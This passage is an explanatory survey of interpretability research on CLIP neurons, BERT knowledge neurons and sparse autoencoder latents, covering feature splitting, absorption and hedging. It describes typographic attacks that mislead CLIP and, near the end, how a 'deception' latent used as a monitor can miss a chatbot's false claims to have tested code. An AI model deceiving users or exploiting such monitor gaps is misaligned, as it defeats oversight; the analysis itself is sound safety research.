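The vast majority of people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, and the network represents them by combining several neurons. The Trump neuron helps to represent Pence, for example. CLIP has no Jennifer Aniston neuron, but its neuron for *Friends* fires for her. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often tell when a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but they couldn't find a San Francisco neuron. They believe the network encodes the city in some other way, perhaps as a direction.

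Goh and colleagues studied how such combinations might represent emotions. They compared the image neurons with the language network's representation of phrases such as "I feel jealous", and found that jealousy corresponds roughly to a neuron for success plus one for grumpiness, and boredom to one for relaxation plus one for grumpiness. To test this, they raised the activation of the most important neuron in each combination on a blank image, and the score for the emotion word went up. This is evidence that the model uses these neurons, but that each contributes to many concepts rather than representing just one.

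#### When a written label beats the object

Because the same neurons respond to objects and words, a written word can mislead CLIP. When Goh and colleagues added the word "pizza" eight times to a picture of a chihuahua, CLIP's probability for "pizza" rose to 83.7%, and its probability for "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%. They then tested some of these attacks on 1,000 images each. Adding "trash" made CLIP choose "waste container" for 95.4% of the images, although the text changed less than 8% of the pixels. Adding "meow" made it choose "Siamese cat" for 46.5%. These rates aren't typical of all words, because the researchers had searched for words that worked.

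Whether the neuron's firing counts as a mistake depends on its label, as with the "table" unit that fired on the ground. Firing at the written word "pizza" is a mistake if the label is pizza as food. If the label is anything to do with pizza, the neuron fires correctly and the error comes later, when the model treats evidence about a topic as evidence of an object. CLIP's training fits the broader label better, since a picture with "pizza" written on it may well have a caption about pizza. But the attack can't show which label is right, because it changes the activity of many neurons at once, as Mu and Andreas's edited pictures do.

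Goh and colleagues reached a similar view. They generally think of these neurons as the visual version of a topic feature, which responds to things that tend to come up together, and they worry that the name "concept neuron" might lead people to read too much into them. The neurons clearly respond to their topics in several forms, and the model uses at least some of these neurons. But the name "Spider-Man neuron" describes only the most memorable part of what that neuron responds to.

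### Knowledge neurons

In the examples so far, the label is a person, an animal or a mood. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went further and looked for the neurons that express whole facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They searched the feed-forward part of each layer in BERT, which has 36,864 neurons in total, in four steps:

1. Write several prompts that ask for the same fact, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".
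2. For each prompt, raise each neuron in turn from zero to its actual activation, and add up the effect on the probability of the right answer.
3. Keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score for that prompt.
4. Of these, keep the neurons that recur in most of the prompts, to filter out those that respond to a particular wording.

This produced an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. The researchers had adjusted the cut-off in step 4 until the average was between two and five, so the number is not a discovery about how compactly BERT stores facts.

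The score in step 2 looks complicated, but it has a simple meaning. Let *w* be the neuron's actual activation, and let P(*v*) be the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the value *v*. Then the score is

*w* ∫₀¹ P′(*αw*) d*α* = P(*w*) − P(0)

because adding up all the small changes between two points gives the total change. A neuron's score is therefore the probability that the model would lose if that neuron were zero. (The researchers approximate the integral with 20 steps.)

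In their main result, setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, while doing the same to neurons chosen for their high activations lowered it by only 1.5%. But the researchers had selected the knowledge neurons because removing them individually lowers that probability, so a drop was almost guaranteed. The size of the drop is more informative, and it's modest. If BERT gave "Dublin" a probability of 60%, a 29% reduction would leave 43%, and "Dublin" could easily still be its first choice.

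More independent evidence comes from new sentences that Dai and colleagues collected from the web, hiding the answer in each. A fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 when the original sentence mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, but only 0.019 when the sentence was found by searching for just the first part. The neurons were also more active when a sentence stated the relation than when it only mentioned both places. However, the two sentences that most activated the neurons for Ireland's capital both contained "capital and largest city of Ireland", so the neurons might be responding to familiar wording rather than to the fact.

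Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the output weights of these neurons. They subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction 34.4% of the time, and never did when they edited random neurons. This shows that the chosen neurons can affect the answer, but not necessarily that they had stored it, because editing any neuron that is active on the right prompts could insert a new word.

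#### Facts and grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In the sentence "Carl cures those horses", "those" has to be plural because "horses" is. The search found one neuron in BERT shared by the singular words "this" and "that", and another shared by the plural words "these" and "those". By the original standard, these two neurons would hold BERT's knowledge of grammatical number.

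This shows that the search finds neurons that make a particular word more likely, whether or not the reason is factual knowledge. The result doesn't refute the idea that neurons store facts, since a model could store facts and grammar in the same way. Niu and colleagues also report that changing the neurons' activations mostly shifts probabilities and has only a limited effect on which word BERT chooses, and that the patterns the search finds partly reflect how often words occur together.

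Niu and colleagues argue that knowledge of a fact should carry over to other ways of expressing it. If an edit makes a model complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". An edit that changes its answer about who treats a toothache should also change its answer about who treats tooth pain. ROME, a related method that edits a layer's weights instead of individual activations, failed both kinds of test. They conclude that these parts of the model store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, and call the knowledge neuron thesis "at best, an oversimplification".

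Their standard for knowledge is demanding, and a defender could reply that the edits may fail because the model stores the same fact in several places and an edit reaches only one. If so, the edited neurons aren't *the* place where the model keeps the fact. Dai and colleagues called their own studies preliminary and left open whether models can use stored facts more generally, such as in reasoning.

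The search for such neurons has since moved to models that process both pictures and text. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) judges a set of neurons by how much suppressing them damages the target knowledge and how much other knowledge the model retains. An earlier method scored highest on retention but was less effective at suppressing the target, which the paper takes as a sign that the method's neurons weren't strongly related to any specific knowledge. Testing both is an improvement, because suppressing knowledge neurons should damage the target knowledge and leave other knowledge mostly intact. But the tests still only measure what the model loses, and several neurons can be necessary for an answer without any of them containing it.

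## Sparse autoencoder latents and how they change with dictionary size

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) describe a layer using new units called latents. There are usually many more latents than neurons, and many of them are far easier to label. But the researcher chooses the number of latents, and changing that number also changes what they respond to.

### What an SAE computes

An SAE takes a layer's activations as input and tries to output the same activations, after passing them through a code in which most entries are zero:

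1. The encoder computes a number for each latent. It multiplies the layer's activations by that latent's weights, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero.
2. These numbers form the sparse code. For any one input, only a small fraction of them should be above zero.
3. The decoder rebuilds the layer's activations. Each latent has its own direction in activation space, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's number and adds them all up, along with a fixed vector.

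In symbols, if **x** is the list of the layer's activations, the encoder and decoder compute

f_i = max(0, **w**_i · **x** + b_i)

**x̂** = **c** + Σ f_i **d**_i

where f_i is the activation of latent *i* and **d**_i is its direction, scaled to length 1. Training sets the weights, constants and directions to make this loss as small as possible on average:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ f_i

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many latents at once, and the researcher sets its weight λ. (Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the *k* largest activations.)

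The constant in the encoder helps remove false signals caused by overlapping directions. In the two-neuron layer described at the start, a car gave a projection of 2.8 onto the dog direction, although there was no dog. An encoder that triples the projection and subtracts 8.5 leaves a dog's 4.2 almost unchanged but turns the car's 2.8 into zero.

Nothing in the loss refers to concepts or to what the model later does with the activations. Researchers label each latent afterwards, based on the inputs that activate it, so the label can be wrong in all the ways a neuron's can.

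### Why latents were an advance on neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents. A single member of the team rated a sample of latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which, using examples from each unit's full range of activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't guess what it responded to. The median latent scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

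One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent and 98% of those that activate it strongly. When Bricken and colleagues looked through the top 20 texts for every neuron, they found Arabic in only one text for one neuron. Someone who labelled the neurons from those texts would not have guessed that the model had a direction for Arabic.

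Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) studied vision models with many more raters, recruiting 481 people online for *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that don't, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Network and version of the test | Correct answers for neurons | Correct answers for dictionary directions |
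|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, contrasting images of similar kinds of object | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, contrasting images of similar kinds of object | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the harder version, people can't succeed just by noticing that, say, the correct image doesn't show a monkey. The share of wrong answers for ResNet-50 there fell from about 24% to 15%, and in both networks the dictionary directions were easier to recognise in deeper layers.

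This supports dictionaries in general more than SAEs in particular. Colin and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, not an SAE, to learn ten directions from the 300 images that most activated a given neuron, and tested the direction that was most often the strongest. The test also used images that activated each unit most strongly, so it provides little evidence about weaker responses. People did much better than chance on neurons too.

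Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAEs with the neurons of the language model Gemma-2-2B. They measured how much each unit's activations differ between texts from different categories. The score is 0 if the activations have the same distribution in every category and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. For encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the score averaged 0.405 for the model's neurons, 0.621 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.680 for one with about 65,000. SAEs also scored higher than neurons on the other four datasets.

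Some of this increase probably comes from how the score is calculated. A unit scores 1 if all its activations come from a single category, so a latent that fires on just one text gets a perfect score. Large dictionaries are likely to have many latents that rarely fire. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) points out that such scores are also limited by their need for concept labels from outside the model, and therefore proposes a measure that doesn't use them. With labelled categories, a latent that responds to two unrelated things within one category would still appear to have a single meaning.

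SAEs also reduce overlap without removing it. Fereidouni and colleagues picked the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of the model's top neurons were common to all four, compared with 18% of the top latents in the smaller SAE. When they zeroed a concept's units to remove it, latents were more precise than neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons. Latents had a clear advantage when the researchers instead reduced activations according to how typical each value was of the concept.

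### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The most famous latent comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream midway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

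One latent in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and its strongest activations are almost all on references to it. The latent also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Unlike a neuron that fires on a particular English phrase, it responds to descriptions of the bridge in other languages too. When the researchers gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, this latent had the highest average activation of all the latents each time.

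The label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits the latent's weaker activations less well, since they include other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that the latent usually has nothing to do with the bridge when it is active, and that naming latents after their strongest examples may give false security. Templeton and colleagues accept that latents become less specific at low activations. They suggest several possible reasons, including that weak activations express low confidence, that the SAE separates features imperfectly, or that the label is slightly wrong. They defend their approach by arguing that the largest activations influence the model's behaviour most. That is a good reason to care most about strong activations, but the name still doesn't describe most of the cases in which the latent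 fires.

To test the latent's effect, the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a version of this model online for 24 hours. In its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic told the public that researchers had found "millions of concepts" in the model's "mind".

The steering result is real evidence for the label. The researchers had named the latent from the texts that activate it, and the SAE's training took no account of the latent's effects on the output. The effect could easily have been something else, and it matched. But a value ten times the maximum never occurs in normal use, so the experiment shows what the direction can make the model do, not what a weak activation does when the model reads about Alcatraz. It also doesn't show that the model needs this latent to talk about the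 bridge. (How well steering works compared with simpler methods is a separate question.)

Templeton and colleagues tested a latent for errors in code more thoroughly. It fired on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, which rules out "typo" as a label. Raising its activation made the model report an error in correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made the model ignore a real bug and predict the output of the corrected program. The researchers say they haven't shown that the latent covers every kind of error.

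### How one latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues varied the dictionary's size and found that larger dictionaries had more latents for the same thing. They called this feature splitting.

The main example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent seemed to fire on all base64 text. In a dictionary of 4,096, three latents together covered about the same text. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers noticed that it fired on strings that decode to ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents.

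The split into letters and digits reflects a real difference in what the model predicts. Its tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit never directly follows a single-digit token in base64. The digit latent therefore supports digits as the next token much less than the letter latent does. The smaller dictionary wasn't wrong, but it merged cases that the model treats differently.

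Bricken and colleagues found that latents can both split and merge as the dictionary grows, so they don't form a simple tree. One of their larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts. It would be odd to say that the model has a hundred concepts of "the", but also odd to say that it has only one, since "the" is followed by different words in a text on machine learning than in a text on topology.

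To explain why latents split as the dictionary grows, *Towards Monosemanticity* conjectures that the model has clusters of very similar "true features", and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one latent. A larger dictionary would then show the same structure in more detail, so finding the correct number of latents would matter less than it might seem. The conjecture also predicts that an unlimited dictionary would eventually settle on an ideal list of features.

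### Concepts with no latent of their own

Larger dictionaries also contain latents for things that smaller ones leave out. The 4-million and 34-million dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart among the related latents in the smallest dictionary. Even in the largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them.

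To check whether a concept had a latent, the researchers gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on its last token. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists" wouldn't count for Feynman, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would make it barely qualify. The measured coverage therefore depends partly on how the explanations are worded.

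The main factor was how often a word appears. In each dictionary, a concept had about an even chance of its own latent if its name made up slightly less than one in *N* tokens of the training text, where *N* is the number of latents that ever fire. This gives the following rough thresholds:

| Dictionary size | Latents that fire | Frequency needed for an even chance of a latent | Latents for San Francisco |
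|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | One in 1 million tokens | 1 |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | One in 2.7 million tokens | 2 |
| 34 million | 12 million | One in 12 million tokens | 11 |

By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. The last column shows that some of the extra capacity instead goes to several latents for one place. San Francisco had eleven, while some boroughs still had none.

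A missing latent therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks the concept. As Templeton and colleagues point out, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises in a similar way, by combining neurons. It's also unclear whether a concept's chance of getting a latent depends on its frequency in the model's training text or in the SAE's, because the two were very similar. If it depends on the SAE's, a researcher could add or remove latents by changing that text, without changing the model.

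### Unique, complete and atomic

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary size gives the right list. They call a set of units canonical if it has three properties:

- It is *unique*, so there is only one such set, with no variations.
- It is *complete*, so it includes every feature needed.
- It is *atomic*, so none of its units divides into smaller ones.

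Leask and colleagues tested completeness with a method they call stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so a researcher can add one more and see whether the reconstruction improves. If it does, the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a *novel* latent. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE was already supplying that information. For example, if the smaller SAE correctly adds 3 units along some direction, a new latent that adds another 3 brings the total to 6 instead of 3. Such a latent is a *reconstruction* latent, and a researcher can add it only by removing the similar latents it replaces.

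Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers used a shortcut. They compared each latent's decoder direction in the larger SAE with every decoder direction in the smaller one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the language model GPT-2 Small, latents whose highest similarity was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, so they classed these as novel. In Gemma 2 2B, the best threshold was 0.4. The classification is approximate, and a latent near the threshold could be partly new and partly redundant.

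A 1,536-latent SAE for GPT-2 Small had 657 latents that were novel compared with a 768-latent SAE. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of these latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE has a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.48 higher than the larger one's on inputs where this latent is inactive, and 0.77 higher where it is active. So the smaller SAE was less accurate in general and was also missing something specific.

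The other 879 latents mostly cover the same ground as the smaller dictionary, but divide it differently. By adding the novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents, Leask and colleagues could turn one SAE into the next size up, with better reconstruction on average at each stage. They found no size at which the list stopped changing, though the largest dictionary they trained for GPT-2 Small had 98,304 latents, far fewer than the largest for Claude. (Whether two dictionaries of the same size agree is another matter.)

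Someone who hopes to find the true features can always train a larger SAE if theirs is incomplete, so incompleteness alone is not a serious problem. But the larger SAE may replace simple latents with combinations of them while filling the gaps.

### Blue squares

Suppose a network represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle), and every picture shows one coloured shape. Leask and colleagues compare two dictionaries that both describe every picture perfectly:

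| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| What they respond to | Each colour and each shape | Each combination, such as "blue square" |
| Active for a blue square | "Blue" and "square" | "Blue square" |
| Number active per picture | 2 | 1 |
| Sparsity penalty per picture | 2 | 1.41 |

The last row assumes that the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and that each feature has strength 1. The two separate latents each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. The combined vector is the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1, so a single latent can produce it with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so the one with nine combinations has the lower loss, but an SAE with only six latents can't use it.

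The network is the same in both cases, but someone reading the labels would describe it very differently. The nine-latent dictionary has no latent for "blue", although the network represents blue separately from shape. A researcher looking for one might conclude that the network represents only particular blue things.

The two-neuron layer has the same problem. A dog in the snow gives activations of (6, 0), for which separate dog and snow latents incur a sparsity penalty of 4.2 + 4.2, or about 8.5. A single latent for "dog in the snow" would reduce the penalty to 6. If the dictionary has that latent, the dog latent can stay inactive whenever there is snow, which is a case of feature absorption. The new latent would point along the axis of neuron 1, the neuron that originally looked polysemantic.

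### Taking "Einstein" apart

To see whether real latents are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues took an SAE with 49,152 latents for GPT-2 Small and trained a second SAE, the *meta-SAE*, to rebuild each latent's decoder direction from a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents". The meta-SAE used an average of four meta-latents for each latent.

A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents including "scientist", "Germany", "famous person", space and astronomy, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. To check whether such lists are informative in general, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents were similar to the latents of an ordinary SAE with a dictionary of about the same size.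 This suggests that many latents in a large dictionary overlap with combinations of latents from a small one.

"Einstein" may be more than the sum of these parts. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the remaining 45% could include whatever is specific to Einstein. The parts also don't amount to a definition. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, the last of which presumably reflects where technology companies are based.

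In their account of splitting, Bricken and colleagues argue that related features should have similar directions because they push the model towards similar outputs, which could also explain the shared parts. "Einstein" and "Feynman" could be separate features that both make words about physics more likely, and a meta-SAE would still find a common "scientist" component. The decomposition shows that the decoder directions have shared structure, but not that the model builds its "Einstein" feature from "scientist" and "German" features. Researchers also have to choose the size of a meta-SAE, so there is no more reason to think the 2,304 meta-latents are atomic than there was for the original latents.

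### Choosing a size for the task

There may not need to be a single right dictionary size, since different tasks suit different sizes. A study of how a model handles computer code might need to distinguish kinds of base64, while a filter that removes all base64 would work better with one broad latent. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and picking the one that suits the task, and they say that SAEs can be useful even if they don't find canonical units. When they used single latents to predict known properties of texts, such as the sentiment of a review, the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset. In a test of removing one concept without disturbing others, larger dictionaries generally did worse.

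This is a good defence of SAEs as tools, but it drops the claim that the list of latents is an inventory of the model's concepts. A researcher who chooses a dictionary because it has a convenient "blue" latent can use that latent to detect blue things, but can't cite it as a discovery about how the network categorises things, because a dictionary of a different size might have had a "blue square" latent instead. The lists from different dictionaries also aren't always coarser and finer versions of the same categories. The nine combinations can be grouped by colour or by shape, and neither grouping is more basic.

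One response is to train dictionaries of several sizes together. In a Matryoshka SAE, each smaller dictionary is the first part of the next larger one, and each has to reconstruct the activations without the latents that come later. The early latents therefore have to stay general, while later ones can specialise. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026), this training method substantially reduces splitting and composition but doesn't eliminate them.

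Martin-Linares and Ling tried to find a stable core of latents by retraining such an SAE seven times on Gemma-2-2B. After each round, they scored the latents in the smallest nested dictionary by their estimated influence on the model's next-token predictions, kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total, and carried those latents' encoder weights into the next round. From a full dictionary of about 65,000 latents, 197 were kept in both of the last two rounds. There is better reason to think these latents affect the model's predictions than latents chosen only for reconstruction. But 197, like 65,000, is not a count of the model's concepts, because it depends on the 90% cut-off and the size of the smallest dictionary, both of which the researchers chose.

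## Latents that stop firing where their label says they should

When a broad latent splits into narrower ones, the new labels can still be accurate. For example, one dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 2B has separate latents for tokens that start with a capital L and tokens that start with a lowercase l, which can be used together to detect both. Feature absorption is more troublesome because the broad latent still looks broad but no longer fires on some of the cases its label covers.

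### "Starts with S", except for "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a property with an obvious right answer, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to recognise each letter from these activations. They then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model, for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to each probe's.

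In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 was the match for S. It has an F1 of 0.81 as a detector of words that start with S, and its activations suggest that label. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that one word, such as "SHORT", fires instead.

Two ablations show that the first-letter information went into latent 1085. The researchers first set each latent to zero in turn and measured how much this reduced the gap between the model's score for the right letter and its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 reduced the gap by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Latent 1085 might also contribute something else about "short" that the model needs for the task, so they subtracted the probe's direction from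 latent 1085's direction and repeated the ablation. The effect disappeared, which shows that the model was relying on the part of latent 1085 that points towards "starts with S".

Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 normally does. The model therefore treats "short" like any other S word, and the fault is in the dictionary.

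### Why the gap lowers the loss

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular features, each with a strength of 1, and that "snake" has no latent of its own. An SAE with two latents could handle the words in either of these ways:

| Word | Separate latents | Penalty | With absorption | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snake | "starts with S" at 1 | 1 | "starts with S" at 1 | 1 |
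| short | "starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | 2 | "short" at 1.41 | 1.41 |

With absorption, the "short" latent's decoder direction combines the two features, so it can rebuild both with an activation of 1.41, just as the "blue square" latent did. The encoder also has to keep the "starts with S" latent off for "short", so it gives the "short" feature a weight of −1, which makes the total 1 − 1 = 0. Both versions rebuild both words perfectly, but the one with absorption has a lower sparsity penalty.

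The "blue square" dictionary needed three additional latents to get the same gain in sparsity, because blue and square can each occur without the other. Absorption needs none, because "short" always starts with S. The SAE never has to represent "short" without the S, so it loses nothing by building the S into the "short" latent.

Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result in which decoder directions can be longer than 1, so the penalty for "short" falls all the way to 1. If "short" makes up a share *p* of the inputs and the other S words a share *q*, the average penalty is

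*q* + (2 − δ)*p*

where δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss.

The researchers confirmed the cause with a toy model of four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. Feature 0 was present in 25% of the inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0 and changed nothing else. The latent for feature 0 now switched off whenever feature 1 was present, so it missed a fifth of feature 0's occurrences. The decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 combined both features. The two features that remained independent were unaffected.

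The general latent may weaken instead of switching off. When feature 0 varied in strength, its latent fired at 1.00 if the feature was alone and at 0.22 if feature 1 was also present. When feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases, the corresponding activations were 1.00 and 0.67. Absorption also appeared in an SAE that has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the largest activations, because using one latent for two features leaves room for another latent.

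A sparsity penalty can also remove the specific latents and keep the general one. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this absorption too. Suppose a text mentions *k* kinds of fruit, each represented by a shared "fruit" direction of length 1 plus a distinctive part of length α. Using one latent for each kind gives no error but a penalty of λ*k*, where λ is the penalty for each active latent. A single "fruit" latent reduces the penalty to λ but leaves an error of α²*k*. The single latent gives a lower total of penalty and error when λ is greater than α²*k*/(*k* − 1). With two fruits, apple and banana, and an α of 0.5, that happens when λ is above 0.5. The "fruit" label is then still right, but the dictionary has lost its "apple" and "banana" latents.

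### How widespread absorption is

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. These included hundreds from Gemma Scope, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, and others they trained on the smaller models Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption.

The absorption test is deliberately strict. It first collects all the latents that together detect a letter, so that an ordinary split between capital and lowercase L isn't counted as absorption. It then looks for words that the probe classifies correctly while all these latents are off. A word counts as absorbed only if the latent with the largest effect on the model's answer also points slightly towards the probe's direction, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1. The test therefore misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share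 the absorbed feature. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information from the word to the position where it gives its answer.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts and doesn't use ablation. It counts a case as full absorption when the main latents are off and another latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's projection onto the probe's direction. This test can be applied at any layer, but it can't show that the model uses what the other latent supplies.

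Making the dictionary less sparse doesn't solve the problem. No dictionary's latents did as well as the probes. When few latents were active per token, the first-letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones (high precision, low recall). When many were active, they caught most of the right words but also fired on wrong ones. Averaged across letters, the best compromise was roughly 25 to 50 active latents per token in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest dictionaries.

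The gaps also affect interventions. To make the model give a different first letter, the researchers switched off the latent for the true letter and set the latent for a randomly chosen new letter to its usual value. In layers 7 to 9, edits using the best dictionaries often changed the answer, but they worked completely for some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would explain this, because latent 6510 is already off on "short", so switching it off changes nothing.

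### What a silent "deception" latent shows

Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption matters most when someone needs a latent to catch every case, as with bias or deception. Suppose 10 of every 100 answers from a chatbot are deceptive, and a "deception" latent fires on 8 of them and on none of the honest answers. It doesn't fire on the other 92 answers, 2 of which are deceptive. When the latent doesn't fire, the chance that an answer is deceptive therefore falls from 10% to about 2%, which seems reassuring.

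But absorption produces systematic misses. Perhaps both missed answers falsely claim that the chatbot has tested some code, and the dictionary has a separate latent for such claims. The "deception" latent would then stay inactive whether the claim was true or false, so a programmer who wanted to check the claim would learn nothing from the latent's inactivity. The latent may even be most likely to miss common forms of deception, because frequent concepts are more likely to have their own latents.

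Finding the cases a latent misses requires examples that fit its label, chosen without looking at its activations. The inputs that activate it aren't enough, because every word that activates latent 6510 could start with S even if it misses other words that do. Such examples are easy to collect for first letters, but a reliable set of deceptive answers is much harder to get. With such a set, researchers could also train a probe directly, which would probably detect deception better than the latent does.

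It isn't clear how far the letter results carry over to deception. Every word has a fixed first letter, while the boundary between deception and honest error is vague, and the toy model suggests that looser relationships produce weaker absorption. The missing information is still in the dictionary, so a monitor could watch many latents at once, but this would help only if the researcher knew which latents to include. A label such as "statements about testing code" doesn't show that the latent also carries information about deception. An active "deception" latent can still be good evidence of deception, but an inactive one shouldn't count as evidence of honesty until someone has measured what it misses.

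### Feature hedging

Absorption gets worse in wide dictionaries, but narrow ones have a different fault, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging*. When an SAE has too few latents to give every feature its own, it mixes part of a missing feature into the latent for a related one. The reconstruction error, rather than the sparsity penalty, causes this mixing, which they call hedging.

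Their simplest example has two features and an SAE with only one latent. The general feature occurs alone in 20% of inputs and together with the specific one in 5%. Ideally, the latent would point exactly along the general feature. In the simple case where the encoder and decoder share one direction and have no added constants, we can calculate what happens if the latent includes a little of the specific feature, in a ratio of about 0.24 to 1:

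| Input | Share of inputs | Error of the pure latent | Error of the mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General feature alone | 20% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Both features | 5% | 1 | 0.55 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.050 | 0.038 |

The mixed latent has a lower average error because it makes small errors often but avoids occasional large ones. The trained SAE learned a ratio of about a quarter. A higher sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the specific feature never occurs alone and so the mixture never makes the latent fire more often. Hedging also doesn't require one feature to imply the other. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other.

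To measure hedging in real dictionaries, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose some of whatever the new latents represent. Absorption can be distinguished from hedging because it changes the general latent's encoder but leaves its decoder alone. Hedging was far more severe in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it occurred in every dictionary tested, including the largest, with 65,536. In a separate case study, they added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets, but its label did not indicate that style sheets were mixed into it.

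### Dictionaries designed to keep general latents

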